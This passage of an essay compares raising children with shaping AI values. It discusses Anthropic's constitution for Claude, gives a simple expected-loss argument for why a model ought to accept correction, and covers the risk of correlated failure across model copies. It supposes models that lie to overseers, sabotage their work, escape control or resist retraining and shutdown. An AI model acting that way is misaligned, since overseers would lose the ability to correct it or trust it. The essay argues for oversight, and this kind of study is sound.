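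Lewis's distinction also complicates the case for explaining values to models. A developer can choose reasons because it believes them or because they change the model's behaviour, and the training text could be the same in both cases. The researchers who justified safety rules by loyalty to America were testing whether that reason worked. This was a legitimate experiment, but it would be strange to bring up a child that way. To teach as Lewis's old birds do, a developer would have to accept the reasons itself and be willing to learn from a good objection.

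### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tries to combine human control with values that a model can endorse. It mostly explains its reasons instead of only giving rules, and hopes that Claude will come to see the values as its own. It invites Claude to say where it disagrees, and concedes that Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the values are right, because it trains Claude on the document. The cheese experiment supports that caution, since its models adopted whichever political or economic values its documents described.

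During the current period of AI development, however, Anthropic asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical values. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, escape their control or resist retraining and shutdown. The young vegetarians behaved in much the same way. They refused to eat meat, but they didn't condemn others for eating it or, as far as we know, secretly try to stop them.

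Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. It compares four possibilities, roughly as follows.

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | People lose a little when they correct it mistakenly | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can put it right | The result could be a catastrophe |

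Let *p* be the chance that the model's values are bad, *L* the loss if such a model resists correction, and *c* the cost of having a good model give way when it was right. Accepting correction is better if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With invented numbers, if *p* is 2 per cent, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 5, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4.9. So even a model that is 98 per cent likely to have good values should accept correction. The result depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a mistaken correction. The ratio here is 200 to 1, and most people would put it far higher.

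The calculation assumes that the people doing the correcting are reasonably decent. If they aren't, an obedient model adds to their power. Anthropic partly allows for this by telling Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the model, which is Schwitzgebel's concern. If Claude were a person, retraining it against its considered judgement could seriously wrong it, and *c* would have to include that. Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's moral status and acknowledges the tension.

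Claude has only part of the moral autonomy that we hope for in a grown child. It can judge for itself and refuse to act against its judgement, but Anthropic asks it to let people change that judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to obey on this point even if it isn't persuaded by the reasons, as parents want a toddler running towards a road to obey even if the child doesn't understand why. That makes sense as a precaution, because a model with bad values might be good at finding flaws in the argument.

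### Why a child's dissent is safer

Parents risk little by letting children reject their values, partly because children have little power to act on their own. When Luiz Antonio refused his octopus, the worst outcome was a wasted dinner. McGuire's survey suggested that a child who wants to give up meat is less likely to manage it without her parents' support. A child gains power slowly, over many years in which other people get to know her. As an adult, she lives among people about as powerful as she is, who can argue with her, refuse to work with her or call the police.

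AI systems don't necessarily face these limits. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that modern AI systems are hard to supervise because of their pace, scale and opacity, and that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain them. We also have little reason to expect power to make a learner morally better. Someone who could destroy all opposition from infancy would probably not learn to compromise.

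Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose each of 1,000 teenagers has a 1 per cent chance of adopting some dangerous value, independently of the others. About ten will adopt it, and the other 990 can restrain them. Now suppose a model has the same 1 per cent chance and a company runs 1,000 copies of it. The expected number of dangerous copies is still ten, but either none or all 1,000 will be dangerous, and if all are, no safe copies will be left to restrain them. This example overstates the problem, since real copies can behave differently in different situations, but their mistakes are still much more likely to coincide than those of 1,000 teenagers.

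This is a good reason not to give a new AI system a teenager's freedom along with far more than a teenager's power, though not to deny AI systems autonomy forever. Developers can limit what a system can do, run it alongside models trained differently, and give it more freedom as they gather evidence about its conduct. That would be closer to how parents treat children than complete control or immediate independence.

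Unlike Claude, children become legally free of their parents' control at a fixed age, whether or not the parents approve of how they turned out. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic offers more autonomy as trust grows but sets no date. Anthropic, which sells Claude's work, would also have a large say in when Claude had earned that autonomy.
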